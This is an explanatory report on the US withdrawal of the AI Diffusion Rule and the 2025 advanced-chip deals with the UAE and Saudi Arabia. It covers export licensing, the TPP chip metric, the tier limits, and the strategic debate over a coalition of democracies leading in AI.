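# The withdrawal of the US AI Diffusion Rule and the 2025 chip deals with the UAE and Saudi Arabia

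## Background: chip export licences, the Gulf buyers and the events of May 2025

In May 2025 the United States stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 export regulation that sorted countries into three levels of access to advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips. President Donald Trump toured the Gulf the same week, and officials and companies announced large computing projects with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia. Over the next eighteen months the US government authorised chip exports to both countries, let named buyers in the UAE obtain chips without a licence, and repealed most of the rule.

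Some writers on AI strategy had proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would gain a lead in powerful AI, deny key inputs to adversaries and offer benefits to countries that join. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggested that the American decisions could either strengthen or dilute such a coalition. The deals tie Gulf data centres to American technology instead of Chinese alternatives, he wrote, but without effective governance they could turn out "technically American, but strategically unaligned".

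Different parts of the question need different kinds of evidence. Regulations, for instance, show what a buyer could legally receive, but delivery records are needed to establish what arrived. The sections below therefore discuss each kind of evidence separately, from strategic writings and legal texts to the conduct of governments and the judgments of supporters and critics.

### Why chips are the lever

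Developers train AI models by running enormous numbers of calculations on specialised chips, and they need such chips again to run the finished models for users. This computing power is usually called compute. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, argues that a country with a lead in compute can train the next generation of models sooner, support more AI companies, and answer more queries with more computation for each.

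Governments can also control chips more easily than the other ingredients of AI. Research ideas spread through papers and staff who change jobs, and data is easy to copy, but companies have to manufacture, sell and ship chips. China cannot yet make enough of them. IFP, which was arguing against chip sales to China, estimated that Chinese output of AI chips would equal 1–4% of American production in 2025 and 1–2% in 2026. It calculated that the United States would obtain 21 to 49 times as much compute as China from chips made in 2026 if no chips reached China by sale or smuggling. The range depends on whether one counts the newest Nvidia chips at 8-bit or 4-bit precision. Chips that go to a third country add to that country's capacity, and they may also give Chinese users a way around the shortage.

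The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces export controls for the US Commerce Department. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), it justified the restrictions on military grounds, arguing that models trained on advanced chips can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems. US rules also apply to foreign-made products that are the "direct product" of specified American technology or software, which includes many chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes Nvidia's leading chips, so a shipment from Taiwan to Abu Dhabi can need a US licence.

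### Export licences and country groups

An export licence is government permission, given case by case, to ship a controlled item to a particular buyer abroad. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, described the legal basis in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises the President to regulate exports, mainly through the Commerce Department, which keeps a list of controlled items and can require a licence for them. The requirement can apply to shipments from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers between parties in the same country.

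Exporters can ship items that require a licence if BIS approves their application. BIS publishes a review policy for each licence requirement. Under a presumption of approval it normally grants the licence, under a presumption of denial it normally refuses, and under case-by-case review it starts from neither position. The regulations also contain licence exceptions, which let an exporter ship without applying if the item, the buyer and the use meet set conditions.

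The licences and exemptions that apply to a destination depend largely on its country groups, which are lists in the regulations. A country can be on several lists at once. Group A:5 contains close partners, D:4 contains countries that raise concerns about missile technology, and D:5 contains states under a US arms embargo, including China.

Until July 2026, the UAE was in D:4 and also in D:3, the list for chemical and biological concerns. Exporters therefore could not use the exception for temporary exports to send a drone subject to missile-technology controls to a trade show there, an example BIS gives in *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), published in the Federal Register. BIS then moved the UAE from both lists to A:5, which made that exception and several others available. The move would also have ended the licence requirement for advanced chips, because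 BIS was not enforcing it for countries in A:5. BIS therefore used a special provision to keep the requirement for the UAE, exempting only UAE government agencies and companies on an approved list.

### How the regulations measure a chip

The main test of whether a chip counts as advanced is its total processing performance (TPP). BIS defined the measure in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

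TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions, that the chip can perform each second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third (A × B + C), the basic arithmetic of neural networks. The 2 is there because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers being multiplied. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so the formula gives less weight to speed at low precision. A chip's score is the highest it gets at any bit length, and a chip with several processing units gets the sum of their scores.

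Nvidia's H100, which the company released in 2022, makes a convenient example. NVIDIA lists the main version at 1,979 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers. That figure assumes sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips some of the zeros in its data, and the regulation requires the figure without it, which is half as large: about 989 trillion. The technical reference page *peak FLOPS* arrives at the same number from the hardware. An H100 has 528 tensor cores, the circuits that do matrix arithmetic, and each performs 1,024 operations per clock cycle at 1.83 billion cycles per second. Since operations per second already include the factor of 2, the rest is one multiplication:

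989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP

At 8 bits the speed doubles and the bit length halves, so the result is the same.

The main threshold for control is 4,800 TPP, less than a third of the H100's score. A data centre chip with as little as 1,600 TPP also falls under the strictest category if its performance per square millimetre of silicon is high enough. Nvidia designed the H20, a less powerful relative of the H100, to comply with these thresholds. Regulators can also use TPP to cap a country's total chip imports. The AI Diffusion Rule's limit for most countries was 790 million TPP over 2025–2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025).

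### Gulf access before 2025

The first broad controls on AI chips, in October 2022, concerned China. A year later BIS extended the licence requirement to every country in group D:1, D:4 or D:5 that was not also in A:5 or A:6. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2023) counted Saudi Arabia, Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman and Qatar among the countries affected. *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls*, a client note from the law firm Kelley Drye, used the UAE as its example and attributed the extension to a heightened risk of diversion to China. Diversion occurs when chips sold to one buyer end up serving another that the controls are meant to exclude.

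BIS adopted a presumption of approval for these newly covered countries, except for those under an arms embargo and for buyers with a headquarters or ultimate parent company in such a country or in Macau. From 17 November 2023, sales of these chips to Gulf companies needed a US licence, and under the written policy the companies could expect approval.

G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group close to the UAE's leadership, was a difficult applicant because of its past ties to Chinese firms, notably the telecommunications and chip company Huawei. It promised to cut those ties and, according to Chavez, removed Huawei equipment from its systems and sold its stakes in various Chinese technology companies. It also promised to screen the parties it dealt with against the US government's list of restricted entities.

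In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake and a board seat. G42 agreed to run its AI applications on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and to move key parts of its own infrastructure there. The companies also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, this is a contract between the companies, negotiated with input from the US and UAE governments. It commits them to obey US export law, raise their security standards and guard against diversion of Microsoft's technology. A joint committee is supposed to check compliance every quarter, and Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London rather than in the UAE's courts. Microsoft has said that G42 must also verify its customers' identities to exclude Chinese entities.

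These assurances were stronger than an ordinary cloud contract would contain, but the parties had not released the agreement's text when Chavez wrote in October 2025, so outsiders knew its terms only from company statements and press reports. Chavez classed the removal of Huawei equipment and the sale of Chinese holdings as voluntary steps outside the agreement, which suggests that Microsoft could not have gone to arbitration if G42 had reversed them.

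In September 2024, the US government approved the first export of advanced chips under Microsoft's partnership with G42, with restrictions on access and use. The chips went to a facility where Microsoft ran the computers and G42 owned the building and supporting infrastructure. Projects that G42 ran without Microsoft appear to have been outside both the agreement and the export approval, so neither offered much protection for the chips that G42 hoped to operate itself under the 2025 deal.

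### Who the buyers are

Chavez described G42 as "effectively UAE-controlled", despite Microsoft's seat on its board. At the time of the May 2025 deals, G42's chairman was Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. He also chaired MGX, which G42 and Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds, founded in 2024 to invest in AI and related technology.

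Under the July 2026 rule, G42 and its subsidiary Core42 may receive advanced chips without a licence until 6 April 2027. If they have not become US companies by then, they must apply to keep their licence-free access. MGX still needs licences, though BIS wrote that it intends to review applications involving the company favourably. The rule also gives licence-free access in the UAE to eight American buyers: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

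In Saudi Arabia the main buyer is Humain, an AI company launched in May 2025 that plans to build data centres and develop its own language models. The Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, owns it, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs it.

The UAE and Saudi Arabia are monarchies that do not choose their leaders through competitive national elections. The hereditary rulers of the seven emirates choose the UAE's president from among themselves, and the Saudi king appoints his government. G42 and Humain answer to members of the ruling families, so a promise from either company about who may use its computers is in practice close to a promise from the state.

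### Timeline, January 2025 to November 2026

- **13 January 2025:** The AI Diffusion Rule takes effect, with 15 May as the main date for compliance.
- **15 January 2025:** BIS publishes the rule in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal.
- **13 May 2025:** The Commerce Department announces that it will not enforce the rule.
- **May 2025:** Humain announces agreements with Nvidia and Amazon Web Services.
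- **May 2025:** The United States and the UAE announce a very large AI campus in Abu Dhabi during President Trump's visit.
- **November 2025:** The Commerce Department authorises exports of advanced Nvidia chips to G42 and Humain.
- **December 2025:** The United States launches Pax Silica, a grouping of states on AI and chip supply chains.
- **15 January 2026:** BIS publishes *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which moves sales of Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.
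- **13 March 2026:** White House reviewers announce that BIS has withdrawn a draft rule rescinding parts of the AI Diffusion Rule, as noted in Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).
- **12 May 2026:** GAO decides that the non-enforcement announcement of May 2025 was itself a rule that the Commerce Department had to submit to Congress.
- **10 July 2026:** BIS moves the UAE to Country Group A:5 and gives its government and named companies licence-free access to advanced chips.
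- **15 November 2026:** BIS (2026) announces a rule on remote access to advanced chips through data centres in third countries.
- **19 November 2026:** That rule takes effect and repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

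## What the strategy of a democratic lead asked for

The name "entente strategy" became widely known through *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic. Most of the essay describes the good that AI could do in areas such as medicine and economic development, but Amodei saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy, since it seemed likely to improve propaganda and surveillance. He wanted democracies to have the upper hand when powerful AI arrived so that they could set the terms.

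By "powerful AI" he meant a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone on tasks lasting hours, days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Chip supply limits how many copies can run, so writers who expect such AI care greatly about where the large data centres are and who controls them.

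### Amodei's entente of 2024

Amodei's "current guess" was that a coalition of democracies should seek a clear advantage in powerful AI, even a temporary one. It would secure its own supply chain, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and the equipment for making them. The coalition would use its advantage to build military superiority (the "stick") and offer a share in the benefits of AI (the "carrot") to "a wider and wider group of countries" that supported its strategy to promote democracy. As more countries accepted, the coalition's worst adversaries would become isolated, and eventually they would be better off giving up the competition and taking the same bargain.

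He compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, the programme President Eisenhower proposed in 1953 for sharing civilian nuclear technology. The comparison is loose, because fuel for an ordinary power reactor needs further processing before it can be used in a bomb, whereas the same AI chips can run both medical research and weapons design.

The passage does not mention the Gulf or specify what "benefits" includes. A country might receive new medicines, cheap access to AI models, or the data centres that run them, but only the data centres would give it physical possession of computing power.

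Amodei took the name from a paper that RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, was then preparing. He wrote that the paper laid out roughly the strategy he described. RAND does not appear to have published a paper under that title, so others have debated Amodei's version. RAND also does not hold a single position on the subject. In a later RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argued that the United States should concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, and stated explicitly that this was not a strategy for winning the race.

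### Aschenbrenner's lead and his warning about the Gulf

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, had made a similar case in *Situational Awareness* (2024), four months before Amodei. He expected superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to follow quickly once AI systems could do AI research themselves.

In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner argued that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be militarily decisive. He cited the 1991 Gulf War, in which the US-led coalition barely matched Iraq in troops and tanks but had far better sensors, guided weapons and early stealth aircraft. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000. The example supports the claim that a technological gap of 20 or 30 years can decide a war. His further claim, that a short lead in AI would open a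 gap that large, is a forecast.

He also wanted a lead for safety. Developers might need to pause for six months at a critical moment to check that they could control a new system, or to move much of their compute from improving models to safety research. He argued that a coalition two years ahead could "cash in" part of its lead to do this, but one two months ahead would have no margin. He expected China to be a serious competitor, able to build power supplies faster than the United States and to steal the methods of poorly secured American laboratories. The United States would offer China a deal only when it was clearly going to win. China would then accept limits on the spread of dangerous AI in return for a promise of non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits.

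Aschenbrenner wrote in the same chapter that the United States had to build its large computing clusters at home and "not in dictatorships that offer easy money". Elsewhere in *Situational Awareness*, he asked whether anyone would have done the Manhattan Project in the UAE. He feared that a host government might help someone steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and that the weights might then reach China. The host government might also seize the data centre itself once competition became intense. Even if it did neither, the threat would give it influence over American AI, and he recalled how much the United States had regretted its dependence on Middle Eastern oil in the 1970s. He accepted building the clusters in close democratic allies as an alternative.

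These arguments concern physical possession of the computers, so they still apply when a contract leaves an American company in charge, as Microsoft's arrangement with G42 does. Such a contract makes theft harder but gives little protection against a government that decides to seize the building. The arguments are strongest for clusters that train or run the most advanced models, because a small data centre serving ordinary business customers would be much less valuable to seize.

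### How Amodei's position developed

Amodei addressed the same problem in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, two months after the United States had authorised advanced chips for G42 and Humain. One of the five kinds of risk the essay covers is that a powerful actor uses AI to seize power. The actors he worried about included non-democratic countries with large data centres, because their governments could expropriate them and use the AI for their own ends. He ranked this danger below the one from China.

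Amodei returned to the idea of a coalition in June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. By then he was arguing not only against inaction but also against a "common instinct" to treat AI as a matter of trade policy and aim to spread the American "technology stack", the layers of chips, cloud services and models that customers buy together. On that theory, the United States succeeds when other countries use American products instead of Chinese ones. Amodei thought AI would become the dominant source of military and economic power. He suggested that a country three years behind might resemble medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. If he is right, a large chip sale transfers some national power to the buyer, and American market share is a poor measure of whether the transfer was wise.

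The coalition he proposed in 2026 is more detailed than the entente of 2024. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with each other and work together to deny them to adversaries. They would also coordinate their safety rules, share AI's economic benefits and defend each other against hostile uses of AI. The group would start with "ideologically aligned democracies" and gradually admit less aligned countries that were willing to meet its standards.

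Those standards are demanding. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards similar to ones that Amodei proposed for the United States in the same essay:

- Autonomous weapons must answer to courts, legislatures and senior human commanders.
- The state may not use fully autonomous weapons at home.
- Government agencies may not buy personal data in bulk and analyse it for domestic surveillance.
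- People facing legal or regulatory action have a right to AI advice as good as the government's.

Some of these measures depend on courts or a legislature that can overrule the executive, which the Gulf monarchies would find hard to provide. The United States would not have fully qualified either, since Amodei was urging it to adopt the same measures.

Joining the coalition therefore required more of a country than it had in 2024, and offered more in return. In the first essay, a country outside the core received benefits for supporting the coalition's strategy. In the second, it could become a member with free access to chips, but it had to change how its own government used AI. Amodei was less clear about countries that are neither members nor adversaries. He wrote at one point of denying the supply chain to everyone outside the coalition, and at another of denying it to adversaries. The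 difference could decide whether the UAE and Saudi Arabia received any chips before they met the standards.

Amodei is also an interested party. Chip controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and Anthropic needs large amounts of compute. AI developers have also had dealings with Gulf investors. These interests are a reason to check his factual claims against other sources, including his statement that export controls have been a major contributor to the American lead, but they do not refute his arguments.

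### Tegmark's objection

Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads an AI safety research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, replied to the 2024 essay within weeks. In *The Hopium Wars*, he argued that the entente would defeat itself. He was writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI that can perform essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as a human.

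Tegmark argued that if the West tries to win a race to AGI, China will almost certainly race too, and both will neglect safety to get ahead. Developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so the side that finishes first will probably create something it cannot control. He called this a suicide race, in which both sides lose massively as soon as either one finishes, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser.

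His case depends heavily on the claim about control. He wrote that most safety training teaches models not to say harmful things, which is different from teaching them not to want harmful things. He also expected the first AGI to combine language models with memory, software tools and other components, and he considered research on controlling such systems extremely primitive.

As an alternative, he proposed "tool AI", meaning controllable AI that helps people reach specific goals. The United States and China would each adopt national safety standards out of self-interest, as they have for drugs and aircraft. Developers would have to provide numerical guarantees before building or releasing AGI, much as jet engine makers must show a failure rate below a set limit. The two governments could then align their standards and press other countries to follow.

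Advocates of a democratic lead reply that a lead makes caution possible. Aschenbrenner had already argued in *The Free World Must Prevail* that a treaty would not hold while the race was close. If a few months' lead could bring lasting dominance, each government would be tempted to start a secret crash programme and would fear that the other had done so. In *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) likewise argued that a tight race pushes democracies to cut corners and that a clear lead reduces the pressure. They wanted a larger share of AI data centres to be built in democracies, not faster construction overall.

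Some readers who replied under Tegmark's essay thought that the dispute came down to two probabilities. One of them wrote the relation as follows, where "control" means that humans manage to keep AI aligned with human aims:

P(lasting authoritarianism) = P(lasting authoritarianism | control) × P(control)

People can share a view of dictatorships and still disagree about the entente if they differ on whether humans will keep control of AI. Suppose, for illustration, that two people both see a 60% chance of lasting authoritarianism if humans keep control. If one of them thinks humans have a 90% chance of keeping control, the overall chance of lasting authoritarianism is 54%, and that person has good reason to worry about which government leads. If the other puts the chance of control at 10%, the overall figure is only 6%, and that person has much more reason to fear the AI itself.

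Tegmark answered that building AGI without a convincing plan for control would be "crazy" even for someone who thought authoritarianism much more likely than extinction. Both sides could develop controllable tools and keep deterring each other with nuclear weapons. Another reader asked what he would recommend if China plainly refused to cooperate. The reader thought the United States would then have to race or hope that China changed course.

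The strategy depends heavily on whether China would race anyway. Aschenbrenner assumed that it would as soon as its leaders grasped what AI could do. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that describing AI as a contest for national survival makes such a contest more likely. Advocates also have to assume that whoever leads would use the lead to work on safety, when they could equally use the time to get further ahead. Amodei's 2026 proposals partly address this worry. They include compulsory outside testing of advanced models, including for loss of control, and a government power to block unsafe releases, with coordination between coalition members. But unlike Tegmark's plan, which needs China as a partner, Amodei's treats it mainly as an adversary from which members withhold chips.

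If Tegmark is right, a coalition that acquires compute faster brings the danger closer, wherever it puts the chips. In that case, evidence that the Gulf deals made the coalition more powerful would not show that they made anyone safer.

### The two readings of the Gulf's place

Readers can use these writings to argue for or against the Gulf deals. On one reading, the UAE and Saudi Arabia are the kind of countries the carrot was meant for. They are rich and can choose between American and Chinese technology, and Amodei's 2024 condition was that a country support the coalition's strategy, not that it be a democracy. The RAND paper *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* fits this reading. It noted that the US government had supported Microsoft's expansion in the UAE partly to stop Chinese companies from entrenching themselves there. A reader quoted this passage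 in the LessWrong discussion *America Makes AI Chip Diffusion Deal with UAE and KSA*.

On the other reading, the Gulf states are autocracies that the coalition should keep from acquiring large amounts of compute. Aschenbrenner openly held this view. Amodei's concern about expropriation and his demand that members reject AI-powered repression also support this reading, although he left open a path to membership.

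Phillips-Robins and colleagues took a position between the two. They wanted the United States to work with the Gulf states, which offer energy, capital and fast project approval, but not to rely on them too heavily. They cited the Gulf governments' close ties to China, their interest in using AI for surveillance and social control, and the risk of war in the region. They also doubted that Gulf data centres could serve customers who need fast responses in Asia, or whose laws require data to stay in their own country.

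The two readings conflict less if one separates the benefits of AI from computing capacity. A coalition could give the UAE access to advanced models, and data centres large enough for its own needs, without placing a large part of the world's compute in Abu Dhabi. The order also matters, because a government that delivers chips before negotiating standards has less to bargain with. In Amodei's 2026 version, a less aligned country first meets the standards and then receives the privileges of a member. It would be unfair to fault American officials for missing the particular requirements of that version, which he published a year after the deals of May 2025, but he had already asked for something in return in his 2024 essay.

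### Five tests for the American decisions

None of these authors measured whether a particular agreement strengthened a coalition. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the economics of data centres, but their case for a coalition, like Amodei's and Aschenbrenner's, is an argument about what governments should do. Accurate technology forecasts also do not show that a political strategy would work. In the blog post *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach (2026) checked the predictions in *Situational Awareness* and judged that most of those on technology and infrastructure had come true, gained support or were on course by May 2026. Most of the political prescriptions had not been followed, or policy had moved in the opposite direction. Dubach found no coordinated democratic coalition, and export controls had loosened.

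However, the texts state their aims clearly enough to derive five tests from them. They indicate which changes would count as improvements, but not how much improvement would be enough.

The most basic test, drawn from Amodei's call in 2024 for a "clear advantage" and Aschenbrenner's "healthy lead", is the coalition's share of compute. The result depends on whether compute is counted by location or by owner. Phillips-Robins and colleagues counted by location and reported that the United States hosted about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in 2025, and China 14%. A campus in Abu Dhabi adds nothing to the democracies' share under that method, but a count by owner would include any part of the campus that belongs to an American company. Neither count converts directly into the years of lead that Aschenbrenner used as his measure, because a lead also depends on research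 methods and on keeping them secret.

Control over the compute and its use is a separate test, drawn from Aschenbrenner's warning about seizure and from *The Adolescence of Technology*. It covers who owns the chips, who operates them, whose law applies and who could cut off access. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a host government can tax and inspect a data centre, and can require the operator to take local partners. They thought that hosting even a single-digit percentage of the world's compute could give a country real leverage if it could credibly threaten to take it offline. Foreign providers keep some leverage because AI systems need frequent updates and a seized copy would gradually fall behind. A Gulf project can therefore raise the share of compute the coalition owns while weakening the coalition's control over it.

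Both of Amodei's accounts of the coalition include denying chips to adversaries. For the Gulf deals, the test is whether Chinese users obtained diverted chips or used chips remotely over the internet. American policy towards China also matters, because strict safeguards in Abu Dhabi achieve less if Chinese companies can buy similar chips directly. The January 2026 change to the policy on Nvidia's H200 made such purchases possible.

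The fourth test is what conditions new members must accept. It comes from the 2024 bargain, and *Policy on the AI Exponential* sets out a stricter version. Conditions can cover security, such as a ban on passing chips to Chinese companies, or how the new member treats its own population. A deal with strong security terms and no terms on surveillance would protect American technology but do little to prevent the AI-powered repression that Amodei feared. Public promises also count for less than terms that someone can inspect and enforce.

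The last test is cohesion among the core democracies. Amodei's coalition needs members that coordinate their export controls and trust each other with the supply chain. Phillips-Robins and colleagues had in mind a looser network, without a formal structure or agreement on every part of AI policy. They warned that if the United States did not lead it, other countries would make their own arrangements with Beijing or form rival blocs. They called Pax Silica a good first step, but suspected that its plans for data centres might focus largely on the Gulf. The strategy also assumes that the democracies consider each other, and above all the United States, reliable. A critic in the magazine Current Affairs called Amodei's division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies "shockingly simplistic", and saw the American government itself as a danger. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found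 allied governments' doubts about American reliability understandable. If allies concluded that Gulf monarchies were getting better access to American chips than they were, the deals could weaken the coalition even if every chip stayed under American control.

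## Regulatory texts: the tiered rule, its withdrawal and its repeal

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule five days before it left office. BIS justified it by citing national security and foreign policy, not democracy, but the rule's provisions are relevant to most of the five tests above. The rule limited how much computing power approved American companies could place outside allied countries, set conditions for foreign buyers, and divided America's partners into two groups.

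Regulations show what BIS permitted, not what anyone shipped, and they contain only the reasons that officials chose to publish.

### Why BIS wanted a worldwide licence

Earlier chip controls covered small quantities going to a limited set of countries, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) believed that even a few advanced chips could help a hostile military. The AI Diffusion Rule, officially the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), extended the controls to large quantities going anywhere. Developers need large clusters of chips to train the most advanced models, and BIS expected those models to make some weapons easier to build. It gave the example of a model trained on chemical or biological data that could give non-experts instructions and help them fix problems.

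BIS argued that exporting advanced models, or the means to make them, to any country, even an ally with strong export controls, creates some risk of theft or diversion. It also wanted foreign companies to have enough chips to find uses for AI that American firms would miss. It added that American developers might need large clusters abroad to keep their lead. A general ban on large exports would have defeated both of these aims, so BIS required a licence for exports to every country and then wrote exemptions for buyers and countries it considered safer.

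BIS justified a worldwide requirement partly by citing press and other public reports that Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls. The requirement would show BIS where large shipments went and who received them. BIS also wanted the technology to spread in stages, so that the agency could study the risks of each generation of models before the largest clusters and the most advanced models reached more countries.

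This reasoning depends on BIS's assumption that dangerous capabilities will continue to require very large clusters. BIS based the assumption on the previous decade, in which leading developers had increased the computing power used for their largest models many times over. If smaller clusters could produce equally dangerous models, limits on cluster size would offer less protection. BIS set limits only through 2027 and planned to review later limits every year.

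The rule did not restrict ordinary use of AI over the internet. A company in Riyadh could still send questions to an American model, because BIS was regulating where the chips and models were located.

### The three levels of access

Tier 1 consisted of the United States and 18 partners. Ten of them were European Union members: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The other eight were the United Kingdom, Norway, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. BIS gave two criteria for the list. The government had to have measures against the diversion of advanced technology, and the country needed an "ecosystem" in which companies would use advanced AI to further security and foreign policy interests shared with the United States. BIS named the countries without assessing each one individually.

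Buyers in these countries could receive chips without a licence after signing a certificate promising not to pass the chips to companies outside Tier 1, or rent them to such companies for training the most advanced models. Sellers had to send the certificate to BIS only if the buyer was receiving a total of 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s. The exemption depended on the owner's nationality as well as the location, so a data centre in France owned by G42, which has its headquarters in Abu Dhabi, would have needed a licence for its chips.

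Tier 3 consisted of Macau and the arms-embargoed states in group D:5, including China. BIS kept its existing strict rules for these destinations, with a presumption of denial for advanced chips.

All other countries were in Tier 2. They included Switzerland, India, Brazil, Singapore, all the Gulf monarchies and 17 of the 27 European Union members, among them Poland.

### The limits, counted in chips

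Licence applications for a Tier 2 country had a presumption of approval until the country reached 790 million TPP for the whole period from 2025 to 2027. After that, BIS would apply a policy of denial. With the H100's score of about 15,800 TPP, the limit works out as follows:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100s

The limit applied to the total installed over three years, not to each year. Chips exported before 2025 did not count, and chips that broke or left the country stopped counting. A country could have installed only 25,000 of a newer chip with twice the H100's score. BIS could raise a country's limit by up to 100% if its government gave assurances that it would protect the chips.

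An exemption for small orders allowed each buyer outside Tier 3 to receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The exporter had to ship directly to the buyer, not through a distributor. BIS set the allowance per ultimate parent company, so a group could not multiply it by ordering through several subsidiaries. Under the text of the regulation, only licensed chips counted towards the country's limit, so these small orders would have come on top of it.

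Companies that wanted more could apply to become approved data centre operators, which the regulations call "validated end users". BIS created two kinds. Companies from Tier 1 or Tier 2 could apply to be "national" operators, a status BIS granted for one country at a time. BIS set a rising limit for each national operator in each country, intended to keep its clusters about 12 months, or one generation, behind those needed to train the most advanced models.

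| Route into a Tier 2 country | Limit in TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Licences, whole country, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| Licences, with government assurances | up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| National operator, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| National operator, end of 2026 | 4.27 billion | 270,000 |
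| National operator, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

A national operator's chips did not count towards the country's limit, and a country could have several operators. In theory, three approved companies in the UAE could together have owned about 960,000 H100s by 2027. The limit of 50,000 therefore applied only to buyers that had not accepted the stricter terms, and BIS wrote that it hoped the limit would encourage them to apply. The structure resembles Amodei's 2024 bargain, which offered computing power in return for security commitments.

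The other kind, a "universal" operator, had to have its headquarters in Tier 1. It needed only one approval to build data centres anywhere outside Tier 3, provided it gave BIS 180 days' notice before shipping chips to a new site. In return, it accepted limits on where it put its computing power:

- no more than 25% outside Tier 1
- no more than 7% in any single country outside Tier 1
- for American companies, no more than 50% outside the United States

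An American cloud company with computing power equal to one million H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States and could have placed up to 250,000 in Tier 2, with at most 70,000 of those in the UAE. The limits would have grown with the company's total computing power, so a large American provider could eventually have run more chips in Abu Dhabi than the UAE's whole allowance for licensed imports.

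These percentages would have kept most of each universal operator's computing power in allied territory. That matters for the coalition's share of compute when analysts count it by location, and for control, because a host government can seize or threaten only what is within its borders.

### Model weights

BIS also introduced the first export control on model weights. BIS considered theft of weights a greater danger than diversion of chips, because a thief can copy weights and send them anywhere instantly. The control covered only the most advanced closed models, meaning those whose developers had not published the weights.

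AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces the regulatory text, which exempted a closed model from the control if its developer had trained it with less computation than would be needed to match the most capable published model on widely used benchmarks. More closed models would therefore have become exempt as published models improved.

BIS would apply a presumption of denial to applications to transfer controlled weights to companies headquartered outside Tier 1. A Tier 1 company could store the weights in its own data centre in a Tier 2 country if the data centre met the security requirements. Microsoft could therefore have run a controlled model for customers in Abu Dhabi from a site it owned or operated, but it could not have expected permission to give the weights to G42. BIS also claimed authority over weights produced abroad on controlled American chips, so training the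 model in a foreign data centre with those chips would not have avoided the rule.

### What the rule would have asked of a Gulf buyer

Humain and G42 could each have bought up to 1,700 H100s a year under the small-order exemption. For a larger purchase, they could have used a purchase order to apply for a licence, which would normally have been valid for one year. Those chips would have counted towards a national limit shared by all licensed buyers in the country. An Emirati or Saudi owner of a campus with several hundred thousand chips would have needed approval as a national operator.

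The conditions for that approval were extensive. The company and its parents had to be free of ties to military and military-intelligence bodies, including joint research. BIS would have had to decide what this meant for G42, whose chairman was the UAE's national security adviser. Applicants also had to:

- remove dependence on advanced chips and networking equipment from Chinese companies
- follow the US rules on investing in Chinese technology as if they were American
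- report joint ventures with Chinese companies, and Chinese shareholdings above a low threshold
- exclude anyone who had worked for a Chinese government, military or intelligence body from unescorted access to the data centre

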